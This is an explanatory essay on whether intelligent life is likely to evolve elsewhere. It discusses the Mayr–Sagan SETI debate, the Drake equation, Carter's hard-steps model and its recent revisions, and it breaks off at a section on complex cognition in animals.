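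Sagan's summary was therefore a little unfair, but his objection still holds, because Simpson's reasons support only the narrower claim about human beings. Simpson wrote that the chance of "duplicating man" on another planet was the chance that the planet had shared Earth's history in all essentials. That is plausible for human beings, but Simpson needed to establish that no other history could lead to radio. Otherwise, his argument would not apply to a mollusc that built radios.

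Other founders of modern evolutionary theory disagreed about this. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky imagined a planet that already had every species of the Eocene, an epoch that began about 56 million years ago. He argued that even on that planet, humans would evolve again only if the same mutations occurred in some 50,000 genes and selection favoured them again. H. J. Muller, a geneticist who had been Sagan's mentor, also thought that accidents decide which mutations take hold, and he expected alien bodies to vary widely. But he thought intelligence was a natural product of evolution.

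### Mayr's eight conditions

Mayr listed eight conditions that SETI would need in order to succeed, and rated each of them.

| Condition | Mayr's rating |
|---|---|
| 1. Life can begin repeatedly | Probable |
| 2. Other habitable planets like Earth exist | Probable |
| 3. Conditions on the planet allow intelligent life to develop | Improbable |
| 4. Life there adapts "toward" high intelligence | Highly improbable |
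| 5. A species becomes intelligent enough to found a civilization | Improbable |
| 6. The civilization can send and receive signals | Improbable |
| 7. Its members have sense organs suited to electronic signals | Improbable |
| 8. It survives, and keeps sending signals, for a long time | Improbable |

Mayr argued that six of the eight conditions for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence to succeed are improbable, and that multiplying these six improbabilities gives "an improbability of astronomic dimensions". He did not put a number on any of them.

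To defend his rating of the fourth condition, Mayr surveyed the history of life. For 2 billion years there were only prokaryotes, in perhaps 50 to 100 lineages, and none became intelligent. After eukaryotes appeared, none of the millions of species of fungi and plants did either. The animals branched into 60 to 80 phyla, and only the chordates led to what he called genuine intelligence. Among the chordates only the vertebrates did so, among the vertebrates only the mammals reached high intelligence, and among some 24 orders of mammals only the primates. Mayr thought the best evidence that high intelligence is improbable was the millions of lineages that never evolved it.

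One could trace the elephant's trunk through the tree in the same way, since only one branch at every fork leads to elephants. This shows where a trait evolved, but not how likely it was that some branch would evolve it. Many of the lineages Mayr counted as failures had no realistic chance of evolving intelligence. Mushrooms, for example, have no nervous system to enlarge. Sagan also objected to the first step, because prokaryotes are our ancestors, and some of their descendants therefore did become intelligent.

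Mayr then estimated that billions of species had existed, perhaps as many as 50 billion, only one of which had founded a civilization. He assumed that 30 million species are alive today and that the average species lasts 100,000 years.

Mayr's estimate of 50 billion species is very rough. If there had been 30 million species at all times since life began, and they were replaced every 100,000 years, the total would be more than a trillion. At that rate, 50 billion species would arise in about 170 million years, so Mayr presumably assumed that there were far fewer species for most of the past. He admitted that exact figures were difficult to provide, but his argument hardly depends on the total.

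### Two explanations of rarity

Selection produces useful traits repeatedly. According to Vakoch, Mayr argued in 1985 that eyes had evolved at least 40 times in unrelated lineages but intelligence only once. In 1995 he could think of only two reasons why intelligence had not evolved more often. Either selection does not favour high intelligence at all, or it is extraordinarily difficult to acquire.

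Mayr thought high intelligence might be rare because natural selection doesn't favor it, and he noted that millions of other species get along fine without it. He also thought it might be very hard to evolve. Brains use a great deal of energy, which he thought was why only warm-blooded animals had any real intelligence. Even in our own lineage, the modern brain appeared only in the last 6 per cent of the time since the split from chimpanzees. Mayr cited a suggestion that our ancestors first had to stop living in trees, so that mothers had their arms free to carry helpless babies while the babies' brains finished growing.

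The two explanations have different implications for other planets. If high intelligence is useful but hard to reach, more lineages and more time should eventually produce it. If selection does not favour it, they will help much less. Mayr did not choose between the explanations, although his conclusion is much safer under the first.

Sagan believed that intelligence is an advantage, other things being equal, and that fossils show a general trend towards it. Mayr replied that Sagan was wrong, because bacteria, fungi and plants should have become smart if being smart were better. But Sagan had said "other things being equal", and they rarely are. In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, the biologist Anna Dornhaus compares two kinds of bee. Some cactus bees visit a single species of cactus and can recognise and handle its flowers without learning. Bumble bees can learn to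 feed from almost any flower, but a young one wastes time and makes mistakes. Cactus bees do better in surroundings that never change, and bumble bees do better in surroundings that change in ways an animal can learn about. Selection therefore favours learning in some ways of life and not in others, so both men's general statements were too simple.

Dornhaus adds a third explanation of rarity to Mayr's two. Learning, tool use and flexible problem solving have evolved many times, but human intelligence seems to go far beyond what survival required. It may have evolved because it impressed potential mates, like a peacock's tail. Selection would then have favoured high intelligence, but for a reason that might seldom apply to other species. The hypothesis concerns one lineage and is difficult to test.

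### Many roads to a radio telescope

Sagan's main argument was that evolution might produce functional equivalents of humans in many ways. Even if each way was very unlikely, their combined probability could be substantial. Counterbalance's *A Rare Intelligence?*, a reply to DeVore, similarly argues that the rarity of the brain's abilities matters, not the rarity of its hardware.

The arithmetic is sound. If there are 1,000 separate routes to a radio telescope and each has one chance in 10,000, the chance that at least one succeeds is nearly 10 per cent. But this calculation assumes that the routes are independent. If all of them require complex cells, the chance that any succeeds can be no higher than the chance that complex cells evolve. The single origin of the eukaryotes is therefore a more serious problem for Sagan than the millions of unintelligent fungi. Sagan did not say how many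 routes there were or which steps they shared.

Sagan also tried to estimate how long a technological species takes to appear. Earth needed about 4.6 billion years, and he took this to be typical. He described a curve for the chance that a planet has produced technical intelligence by a given age. The chance starts very low, reaches about 50 per cent at 5 billion years and perhaps approaches 100 per cent at 10 billion. A second curve shows how many Sun-like stars there are of each age. Multiplying the chance at each age by the share of stars of that age, then adding the results, gives the share of these stars that have had a technical civilization. If equal numbers of stars were 1, 5 and 10 billion years old, for example, that share would be about half. Since many stars are older than the Sun, he expected any civilization we heard from to be considerably more advanced than ours.

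Mayr dismissed Sagan's curves as linear and "strictly deterministic". He misread them, because the first curve gives probabilities, and Sagan said that some planets would doubtless never produce a civilization. The real difficulty is that the height of the curve is unknown. Earth's history gives only one date at which a civilization arose, and that date fits a curve that levels off at one in a million as well as it fits one that climbs towards 100 per cent.

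### Would asteroids force civilizations to build radios?

Mayr had argued that few civilizations would develop radio, since only one of at least 20 on Earth had done so. Sagan replied that the civilization with radio telescopes also had the most advanced weapons. Western Europeans destroyed the Aztecs, who had a better astronomical calendar than their conquerors and might have developed radio in a few more centuries or millennia. The first civilization to develop radio can prevent others from doing so, so there may be only one success even if several others would have succeeded later.

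Sagan then argued that any civilization would need radio to last. He put the chance that an impact would destroy our civilization in the next century at about one in 2,000. At that rate, a civilization with no defences has about a 5 per cent chance of destruction in 10,000 years and more than a 99 per cent chance in a million. Tracking and deflecting asteroids requires radar and radio. He concluded that natural selection would therefore force every long-lived civilization to develop the technology that SETI needs.

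Mayr called this totally unrealistic and asked how selection would lead the survivors of earlier impacts to develop electronics. He had found a real weakness, because impacts could remove civilizations without radio but would not create any that have it. If Sagan is right, nearly all very old civilizations have radio, but there may still be very few of them. The survivors of a civilization that collapsed after an impact might also found another.

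### Extrapolating from one planet

Sagan's sharpest criticism was that Mayr used the evidence from Earth inconsistently. Mayr treated life on Earth as a guide to life elsewhere when he counted the species that had not become intelligent, but ignored that Earth had produced a technological species with, by Sagan's estimate, another 5 billion years of evolution still to come. Sagan wrote that if we can extrapolate from Earth, we should expect enormous numbers of similar planets, each with enormous numbers of species and at least one technological species, and that if we can't, Mayr's figure of one in 50 billion is useless.

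Mayr's count gives a rough estimate of how often a species on Earth has founded a civilization. To apply that rate to other planets, he would have to assume that their species are like ours and estimate how many they have. He never made that estimate. In his final reply he objected that there was no evidence that other planets had enormous numbers of species. That is true, but without some assumption about the number, we can't use his rate to judge how likely civilizations are on those planets. Sagan's extrapolation is no safer. He admitted that his arguments were not compelling, but thought the same of the arguments against him.

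In his last contribution, Mayr narrowed his claim. He said he was discussing how likely anyone was to establish the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence "with the available means", not whether such intelligence was possible. He put that probability at virtually zero and said the failure he expected would not show whether intelligence existed somewhere. Sagan took this as a concession.

Mayr was partly returning to where he had started, since his opening question was about SETI's chance of success. But in his previous reply he had said that the issue was whether high intelligence and an electronic civilization would evolve on an inhabited world, and he had called high intelligence utterly improbable. Claims about SETI's chance of success need different evidence from claims about how likely intelligence is to evolve, because a search could fail if civilizations are short-lived, far away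 or silent, even if intelligence evolves on most planets with life.

### One chance in 50 billion, 50 billion times

Suppose we accept Mayr's figure and give each species one chance in 50 billion of founding a civilization. If a planet has 50 billion species and each is an independent trial, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000,000,000)^50,000,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

Among ten billion such planets, more than six billion would have a civilization at some point. Mayr's argument therefore depends on treating rarity per species as if it were rarity per planet. The total number of species does not affect the result, which would still be 63 per cent with one success in 5 billion species or in a trillion.

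One success is a poor basis for estimating a rate, so this does not show that 63 per cent of living planets produce civilizations. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 successes per planet on average, which puts the chance of at least one between 2.5 and 99.6 per cent. Even the lower figure may be too high, because only a planet with at least one success has observers to count its species.

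Species are also not independent trials, because closely related species inherit similar brains, limbs and ways of life. When the first primates evolved grasping hands, the chance of producing a civilization changed for all their descendants, while it stayed near zero for plants. Successes should therefore cluster, so an average of one civilization per planet could mean that a few planets have several and most have none.

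Shared early steps can make an even greater difference. Suppose that only animals with nervous systems can found civilizations, and that such animals evolve on one living planet in a thousand. If planets with these animals have a 63 per cent chance of producing a civilization, the chance for living planets overall is only 0.06 per cent. Biologists on a successful planet might still count one success in 50 billion species, as Mayr did. His count can't show how rare the early steps are, because every species he counted belongs to a history in which those steps had already happened or were about to.

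### Six improbable conditions

Sagan observed that Mayr had essentially gone through the Drake equation and attached words to its terms instead of numbers. The astronomer Frank Drake devised the equation in the early 1960s to estimate *N*, the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy. The version printed with the debate is

*N* = *N*\* × *f*ₚ × *n*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*꜀ × *f*_L

*N*\* is the number of stars in the galaxy, *f*ₚ the fraction with planets, and *n*ₑ the number of planets per system suitable for life. The next three terms are the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins (*f*ₗ), the fraction of those that evolve intelligent life (*f*ᵢ), and the fraction of those that develop a civilization able to communicate (*f*꜀). The last, *f*_L, is the fraction of a planet's lifetime during which such a civilization exists. Mayr and Sagan agreed that planets and life were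 probably common, but disagreed about the last three terms.

The Drake equation shows which quantities matter, but their values have to be estimated separately. Preuss and Bolin, in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of letters and comments that *Physics Today* published in 1982, complained that scientists had hardly questioned the claim that the galaxy was full of civilizations. In the same issue, the biologist Leonard Ornstein reported Drake's estimates for a version of the equation that starts with the rate at which stars form and ends with the average lifetime of a civilization, *L*. Drake's other values multiplied to one per year, so *N*, the number of civilizations in the galaxy, equalled *L* in years. If civilizations last 10,000 years on average, the galaxy has 10,000 of them. Ornstein's guesses for the origin of life and of intelligence, multiplied together, were a trillion times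 lower than Drake's, which for the same lifetime would leave one civilization in every 100 million galaxies like ours.

Much of that gap comes from *f*ᵢ. Drake set it at one because he thought the fossil record showed brains constantly improving. Ornstein doubted that even the camera eyes of octopuses and vertebrates had evolved entirely independently, so he did not think they showed that evolution would repeat something as complex as intelligence. In a chapter of *Life In The Universe*, Owen Lovejoy questioned the assumptions that living systems tend to become more complex and that complexity naturally leads to intelligence.

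Mayr's six improbable conditions have the same problem, because "improbable" could mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.01. If each condition has a probability of 0.1, they multiply to one in a million, which still leaves 10,000 civilizations among ten billion planets that meet his first two conditions. If each has a probability of 0.01, the product is one in a trillion, and there are probably no civilizations among those planets. The number of civilizations depends on the number of planets as well as the product, but Mayr assumed that a small product means few or none.

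Some of Mayr's conditions also overlap. The seventh, sense organs for radio signals, is redundant because a civilization that can already send and receive the signals does not need such organs. Humans have none, and as Sagan put it, "Physics is enough." The fifth largely repeats the fourth, because Mayr used "high intelligence" to mean the kind needed to found a civilization. Without the fifth and seventh, four factors of 0.1 leave a million cases instead of 10,000.

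The probability of the eighth condition, however, may be much lower. On a planet that lasts 10 billion years, a probability of 0.1 means that civilizations survive for a billion years. If they survive for only 10,000 years, the probability is one in a million. With the other five factors still at 0.1, the expected number of civilizations at any one time falls from 10,000 to 0.1.

Mayr made the point with a fable in which alien astronomers send signals to Earth for a billion years, give up in 1900 and conclude that nobody intelligent lives here. The fable is a good argument that two civilizations could easily miss each other, but it doesn't support the claim that intelligence rarely evolves, because Earth does eventually produce people who can build radios. Only the third, fourth and fifth conditions are relevant to how often intelligence evolves. If each is given a factor of 0.1, ten million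 out of ten billion planets would produce a civilization at some time.

An outcome can lie anywhere between inevitable and unique. In an exchange published in Scientific American, Dawkins told the writer Michael Shermer that he was leaping from one extreme to the other. Dawkins agreed that if humanoids were close to inevitable, they should have evolved more than once on Earth. But he argued that their evolving only once here is no reason to think they are so rare that the universe contains only one such species.

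### Biologists, physicists and the search

Mayr thought that SETI's supporters were almost all astronomers, physicists and engineers who did not understand the biology. Sagan replied that biologists including Francis Crick, Edward O. Wilson and Gould had signed his 1982 petition in favour of searching. Gould's signature was compatible with his emphasis on contingency, since he had left open whether some non-human form of intelligence would evolve.

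Recent evidence does not support Mayr's generalisation. Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues polled researchers in 2024 and found no significant difference between physicists and biologists (*Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*). Among astrobiologists, 86.6 per cent agreed that at least basic life probably exists elsewhere, 67.4 per cent that complex life does, and 58.2 per cent that life with cognitive abilities like ours or better does. Only 10.2 per cent disagreed with the last statement. Agreement fell more between basic and complex life than between complex and intelligent life, whereas the only step Mayr called "highly improbable" was the one to high intelligence. But the survey asked about the whole universe, so someone could agree with all three statements and still share Mayr's doubts about SETI.

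Sagan's final answer to Mayr was that only a search could settle the question. A confirmed signal would do so at once, but Mayr was right that a failed search would reveal little about whether intelligence exists. Sagan put the number of stars in the galaxy at 400 billion. If 10,000 of them, or one in 40 million, had civilizations, a perfect search of a million stars chosen at random would have only about a 2.5 per cent chance of including one. But Sagan thought the most likely transmitters were ancient and powerful, in which case a search could cover far more stars, even in other galaxies.

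Sagan also hoped that astronomers would find simpler life by detecting gases that do not normally occur together, such as methane and oxygen. So far they have found nothing that most experts accept. *Does a distant alien world harbor promising signs of life?* (2026) reports that fewer than 7 per cent of astrobiologists in a recent survey believed that scientists had found signs of life on K2-18b, the subject of the best-publicised recent claim. Mayr and Sagan were both optimistic about the fraction of suitable planets that have any life, but even that fraction is still a guess.

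## What can the timing of human origins tell us about the odds?

Sagan treated the 4.6 billion years that Earth took to produce a technological species as roughly typical. One difficulty is an *observation selection effect*, a bias in evidence that arises because only places that produced observers can be observed from within. Whether half of all habitable planets produce intelligent life or only one in a billion does, everyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where intelligence arose. Our existence fits both rates equally well, so we can't use it to choose between them.

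In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), the astrophysicist Brandon Carter compares judging the odds of life from Earth alone to working out whether mice or rats are eating the wheat in a barn. Someone sets an ordinary mousetrap and catches a mouse. This is little evidence against rats, because the trap could hardly have caught one. Similarly, the first living planet we could examine was bound to be our own. A second habitable planet, picked without knowing whether it had life, would provide real evidence.

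The date we appeared may still be evidence of how likely intelligence is to evolve. If intelligence usually evolves quickly, most observers should live on young planets, but if it usually takes far longer than planets last, the few who exist should tend to live on older ones.

### Carter's coincidence

Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilization on Earth, and the Sun burns hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion. Carter thought it odd that these figures were so close. The pace of evolution depends on the complexity of living things, and the Sun's lifetime depends on gravity and nuclear physics, so one period might have been thousands of times longer than the other.

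He then considered how long evolution would take, on average, to produce a civilization if a planet stayed habitable forever. There are three possibilities:

- *Much less than the Sun's lifetime.* Civilizations would then usually appear on young planets. Ours did not, and Carter could think of no reason why it should have been greatly delayed.
- *About the same as the Sun's lifetime.* Our date would then be unsurprising, but two unrelated processes would have to take the same time by coincidence.
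- *Much more than the Sun's lifetime.* Most planets would then run out of time, and the few that succeeded would have been unusually fast. They would have had no reason to be even faster than necessary, so most would succeed after a substantial part of their star's lifetime had passed.

Carter chose the third possibility and concluded that civilizations like ours are probably exceedingly rare. This possibility fits the date of our origin. If intelligence depends on one random event, and the average wait for that event is a trillion years, about 1 per cent of planets would produce intelligence within 10 billion years. The dates would be spread almost evenly over that period, so one near the middle, like ours, would be quite ordinary.

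### The mathematics of hard steps

Carter turned this idea into what is now called the *hard-steps model*. A *hard step* is a necessary evolutionary transition whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. The model leaves out easier steps because they happen quickly enough to make little difference.

Suppose a step has a constant chance λ of happening each year. The chance that it has happened by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* when the expected wait, 1/λ, is much longer than *t*. If a planet needs *n* such steps, the chance that it has completed all of them is therefore proportional to *t*^*n*. Doubling the time available doubles the chance of completing one step but multiplies the chance of completing four by 16.

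Now consider only the planets that complete all *n* steps within the habitable lifetime *T*. The chance that one of them had already finished by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)^*n*, which gives an average finishing time of *nT*/(*n* + 1). The intermediate steps tend to be evenly spaced. They behave like *n* points dropped at random on a line, which on average divide it into *n* + 1 equal parts, so the expected date of step *m* is

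*mT*/(*n* + 1).

This formula does not depend on the rate λ. On the lucky planets, a step with an expected wait of 100 billion years takes about as long, on average, as one with an expected wait of 100 trillion. The steps are evenly spaced even if some are harder than others, as long as all of them are hard.

We can estimate *n* by finding how many steps would put the last one about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, when humans appeared.

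| Hard steps (*n*) | Expected date of the last step if *T* is 10 billion years | Expected date if *T* is 5.5 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 billion years | 2.8 billion years |
| 2 | 6.7 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 3 | 7.5 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 4 | 8.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 5 | 8.3 billion | 4.6 billion |
| 6 | 8.6 billion | 4.7 billion |

With Carter's lifetime of 10 billion years, the best fit is one step. Carter allowed one or two, and suggested the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the evolution of the brain as candidates. He warned that there could be more if Earth became uninhabitable sooner, and later research suggests that it will. The Sun is slowly brightening, and in about a billion years the heat, or a shortage of carbon dioxide for plants, will probably end complex life. For a lifetime of 5.5 billion years, the best fit is four or five steps.

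These estimates are loose because the dates vary widely from planet to planet. If the lifetime is 5.5 billion years and there is only one hard step, that step will still come as late as ours or later on 18 per cent of successful planets. At the other extreme, *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis in which up to 12 steps were consistent with the timing.

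Carter had expected *n* to be much larger, because the fossil record seems to show one necessary advance after another. He came to suspect that many of these advances were improbable but also unnecessary. If the placenta had never evolved, for example, an egg-laying animal might have founded a civilization instead. His model is therefore compatible with Sagan's many routes to a radio telescope, as long as they all include the same few hard steps.

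### How rare is rare?

Because λ drops out of the formula, we can infer almost nothing from the timing about how hard the hard steps were. Suppose a planet must complete two hard steps in order. If the expected wait for each is 100 times the habitable lifetime, about one planet in 20,000 will complete both. If it is a million times the lifetime, about one in 2 trillion will. Among the planets that succeed, the timing of the steps would have nearly the same distribution in both cases.

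Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate the rates anyway. They used a Bayesian method, which starts with a *prior*, a set of weights for how plausible each possibility seems in advance, and adjusts it to fit the evidence. They considered various combinations of the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. Their prior gave equal weight to every tenfold range of expected waiting times, from a few minutes (the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide) to 10 billion billion years. They then corrected for the fact that we could only have observed a history in which every step succeeded.

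In the version with life, complex cells and intelligence, only 0.2 per cent of the final weight went to rates that would give an Earth-like planet more than a 1 per cent chance of completing the sequence. About 94 per cent went to rates that would give it less than one chance in a trillion.

These figures depend a good deal on the prior, which gave 73 per cent of the weight to a chance of success below 1 per cent before any dates were taken into account. The dates are strong evidence against very fast steps, but they cannot distinguish slow steps from extremely slow ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and ask what prior would reverse their conclusion. For half of the final weight to go to rates with more than a 10 per cent chance of success, the prior would have to rule out an expected wait of more than about 6 billion years for any step. They consider that limit unreasonably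 strict. If a step needs many parts to come together by chance before any of them is useful, each additional yes-or-no requirement doubles the expected wait, which soon becomes enormous. This biochemical argument is a good reason to take extreme waits seriously, but it does not draw on the timing of human origins.

The same selection effect weakens a popular argument that life begins easily because it began early on Earth. If several hard steps come after the origin of life, planets where life begins late will seldom complete them in time, so observers will usually find that life began early on their planet. If there are four hard steps, including the origin of life, and 5.2 billion habitable years, life will begin within the first 400 million years on about 27 per cent of the planets that complete all four. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that life would have to have begun within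 about 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable to show that its origin is not extremely rare.

Some philosophers would reject the whole calculation. Under the *self-indication assumption*, our existence is evidence for theories on which there are more observers. If one possible universe contains 10 civilizations and another contains 10 billion, and they are otherwise equally plausible, we are a billion times more likely to be in the second. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that this assumption reverses their result and strongly favours fast steps. They set it aside because it would also favour almost any theory with enough observers, however bizarre. That objection is serious, but philosophers have not settled the matter, so the claim that our existence is not evidence about the odds also depends on a disputed assumption.

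### Steps with long delays

Conditions on Earth were not equally suitable for every step throughout its history. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, adds periods to the model when the next step cannot happen because the planet is still responding to the previous one.

His best example is photosynthesis that releases oxygen, which requires two light-gathering systems working together and a unique catalyst that splits water. Among bacteria, only cyanobacteria have it. Plants and algae acquired it by taking in cyanobacteria, or other cells that already contained them. It therefore seems to have originated only once, as we should expect of a hard step. But oxygen did not accumulate in the air for perhaps another 500 million years, because it kept reacting with gases and minerals. It rose about 2.4 billion years ago, in the Great Oxidation Event.

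The origin of complex cells is Watson's other main candidate. More than a billion years passed before their descendants helped transform the planet again. On one account, fungi and algae spread over the continents and sped up the weathering of rock, which drew carbon dioxide out of the air and caused severe ice ages. Large animals appeared soon afterwards.

If the delays add up to Δ, the expected date of the last step becomes (*nT* + Δ)/(*n* + 1). Setting this equal to the date *t* at which humans appeared gives

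*n* = (*t* − Δ)/(*T* − *t*).

The number of steps is thus the time spent waiting for luck, divided by the habitable time that remains. With *t* at 4.5 billion years and *T* at 5.5 billion, *n* is 4.5 minus the delay in billions of years. A delay of 1.5 billion years leaves three steps. Watson uses a slightly longer lifetime, about 5.7 billion years, and gets a best fit between two and three. He counts the emergence of humans as one of these because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years. That leaves one or two steps in the more distant past.

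The result depends on how well we know the delays, and researchers are still revising them. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which an earlier start to oxygen-producing photosynthesis leads to a longer wait for oxygen in the air. The photosynthesizing organisms bury phosphorus, a nutrient they need, in sediments that release it only once there is oxygen to weather them. In some runs with a very early start, oxygen never rises. A delay that depends on when the previous step happened is harder to handle than Watson's fixed total.

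Donoghue and colleagues also report fossils resembling complex cells that are hundreds of millions of years older than any previously known. Watson already had doubts about this step, because complex cells seem to have appeared fairly soon after the Great Oxidation. If the fossils are what they appear to be, complex cells may have been an almost inevitable result of the new conditions.

### What if no step was hard?

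As the delay in Watson's formula approaches 4.5 billion years, the number of hard steps falls to zero. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose much the same thing in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They suggest that each major transition was likely to happen once the environment allowed it, and that humans appeared late because Earth took so long to become suitable for them. This is the first of Carter's three possibilities, with a reason for the delay that Carter could not think of.

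Their main evidence is oxygen. The table gives their estimates of how much oxygen each development requires, as a percentage of the amount in today's air.

| Development | Oxygen required | When Earth's air reached that level |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001–0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1–1% | Disputed, but not before the Great Oxidation |
| Permanent human settlement | 53–59% | Reliably, about 400 million years ago |
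| Fires in the open air | About 88% | Around the same time |

By these figures, people could have lived on Earth only during the last 9 per cent of its history, whereas Carter's model treats the whole history as available.

Oxygen cannot explain the first two candidates, the origin of life and of oxygen-producing photosynthesis, because both came before there was much oxygen. Mills and colleagues suggest other limits for these. For example, cyanobacteria cannot grow above about 73°C, and some evidence suggests that the early oceans were nearly that hot, although they are much cooler in many climate models.

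Even a precise list of requirements would show only why a transition did not happen earlier, not that it was likely once the requirements were met. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of their model in which land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen levels were high, and intelligence could not evolve until there were land vertebrates. These two steps then looked faster, but more than 60 per cent of the weight still went to rates that would produce intelligence on fewer than one planet in a trillion.

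The new model also needs to explain Carter's coincidence. If geological change determined when humans could evolve, it is unclear why it took up most of the time before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable. Mills and colleagues suggest that other planets may change faster or slower than Earth. But if most changed much faster, we might expect to find ourselves on one of those. If most changed much more slowly, intelligence would be rare for geological reasons, since few planets would produce it in time. Mills and colleagues accept that a version of the hard-steps model would survive if the geological transitions were unlikely.

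The coincidence is less striking, however, if geology set the schedule than if biology did. As far as anyone knows, a random search for a complex cell could take almost any length of time, but some explanations for the rise of oxygen depend on the slow cooling of Earth's interior, which takes billions of years. If those explanations are right, it is not so strange that the schedule was of the same order as the Sun's lifetime. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and the dates alone give little reason to prefer either account.

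### How an easy step could look unique

The better evidence for hard steps may be that the leading candidates seem to be *evolutionary singularities*, events that happened only once. Mills and colleagues list life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The average gap between these five is 0.84 billion years, close to the gap of about 0.9 billion years expected for five hard steps in 5.5 billion years. But an innovation that is easy to evolve can still appear to have evolved only once.

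An innovation may have few origins because the first arrivals keep out later ones. Organisms have evolved two fundamentally different systems for getting energy from light, one using chlorophyll and the other using retinal, a pigment related to vitamin A. Mills and colleagues cite models in which each system does best in conditions where the other does worse, so the two can coexist but leave little room for a third. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* argues that newcomers could not compete, however easily they might have evolved on an empty planet. If so, the number of origins is a misleading guide to how likely the innovation was, because early success reduced the chances of later origins.

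A successful innovation can also destroy the conditions that produced it. Life probably began in an environment without oxygen, and the chemistry that started it could no longer occur there once photosynthesis had filled the air with oxygen. The absence of new kinds of life today is therefore poor evidence that life was unlikely to begin.

Other origins may have happened and left no trace. The amoeba *Paulinella* acquired a photosynthetic partner separately from plants, only about 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists know of three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that such a partnership had formed twice. Similarly, some of the oldest fossils interpreted as complex cells might belong to lineages that arose separately and left no descendants.

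The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij tested this idea in a 2006 survey. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, he compared 23 innovations thought to be unique, including the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. The unique ones were significantly more likely to date from before the Cambrian. Vermeij also looked at groups that had evolved a repeated innovation fairly recently, such as a shell tooth that some sea snails use to catch prey. Among those with a fossil record, between half and three quarters contained five species or fewer. Such small groups could easily vanish, leaving one survivor that looked unique. In his view, as summarised in *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, ancient innovations look unique largely because repeated origins become harder to detect with time. Vermeij concluded, against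 Gould, that even human language would probably appear again in some form.

The survey shows that lost evidence is a serious possibility, but the pattern it found has other possible explanations. If every surviving lineage inherited an early innovation, as with the genetic code, no lineage was left to evolve it independently. Early innovations might also have been harder to evolve. Human language is too recent for hundreds of millions of years of extinction to have hidden earlier cases, so its apparent uniqueness needs a different explanation.

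### What would separate the models?

The two models predict different atmospheres on other planets. Microbial life without oxygen-producing photosynthesis might leave an atmosphere like the early Earth's, while a biosphere more like today's would add oxygen.

| If this is true | Telescopes should find |
|---|---|
| The origin of life is a hard step | Hardly any signs of life |
| Life begins easily, but oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step | Perhaps many planets with microbial life, but hardly any with oxygen from life |
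| No step is hard | Oxygen on many Earth-like planets that are old enough |

Watson suggests that finding oxygen might refute the hard-steps model, but warns that non-living processes, such as the loss of a planet's water to space, can also produce it. Oxygen together with methane, the combination Sagan hoped to find, would be better evidence of life, because the two gases destroy each other, so something must keep replacing them. Even then, the discovery would mainly count against photosynthesis being a hard step, and complex cells or intelligence might still be hard. Signs of technology on many old planets would be much stronger evidence for Mills and colleagues' view.

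Failing to find oxygen would be informative only after a fairly large search. If astronomers examined ten suitable planets and found none with oxygen, as many as a quarter of such planets could still have it, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A long series of failures could also have a geological cause, such as rocks that absorb oxygen faster than life can make it.

Small, dim stars called red dwarfs provide another test. They can last about a trillion years, about 200 times as long as Earth's habitable lifetime. If their planets were as suitable as Earth, the *t*^*n* rule would make each of them about 40,000 times as likely to complete two hard steps, and more than a billion times as likely to complete four. We would then expect to find ourselves orbiting a red dwarf. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that something, perhaps violent flares, makes such planets far less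 habitable. Finding that red dwarf planets are as habitable as Earth would count against the hard-steps model. If no step is hard, the extra time matters much less, because most suitable planets would complete the steps early.

Laboratory work might reveal an easy route to the first cells or to complex ones, and better records of the ancient environment could show whether each transition followed soon after it became possible. A second, independent origin of life would be the most decisive find, because it would rule out the longest expected waits for life to begin. Life on Mars might not count as independent, since rock has traveled between the planets as meteorites and the organisms could be related to life on Earth.

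## Has complex cognition evolved more than once on Earth?

Until astronomers find life on another planet, the best evidence on whether complex cognition would evolve again comes from our distant relatives on Earth. Researchers have reported complex cognition in five main groups of animals. The earlier a group's ancestors split from ours, the fewer inherited traits it shares with us, and the stronger the evidence it provides of a separate origin.

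| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | Brain region most involved |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees and bonobos | About 5–7 million years ago | Neocortex, the layered outer sheet of a mammal's brain |
| Dolphins and other toothed whales | Over 95 million | Neocortex, without one of the usual six layers |
| Crows, ravens and parrots | About 320 million | Pallium, with neurons mostly in clusters instead of layers |
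| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | About 600 million | Vertical lobe |
| Bees and some other arthropods | About 600 million | Mushroom bodies |

### Apes and dolphins

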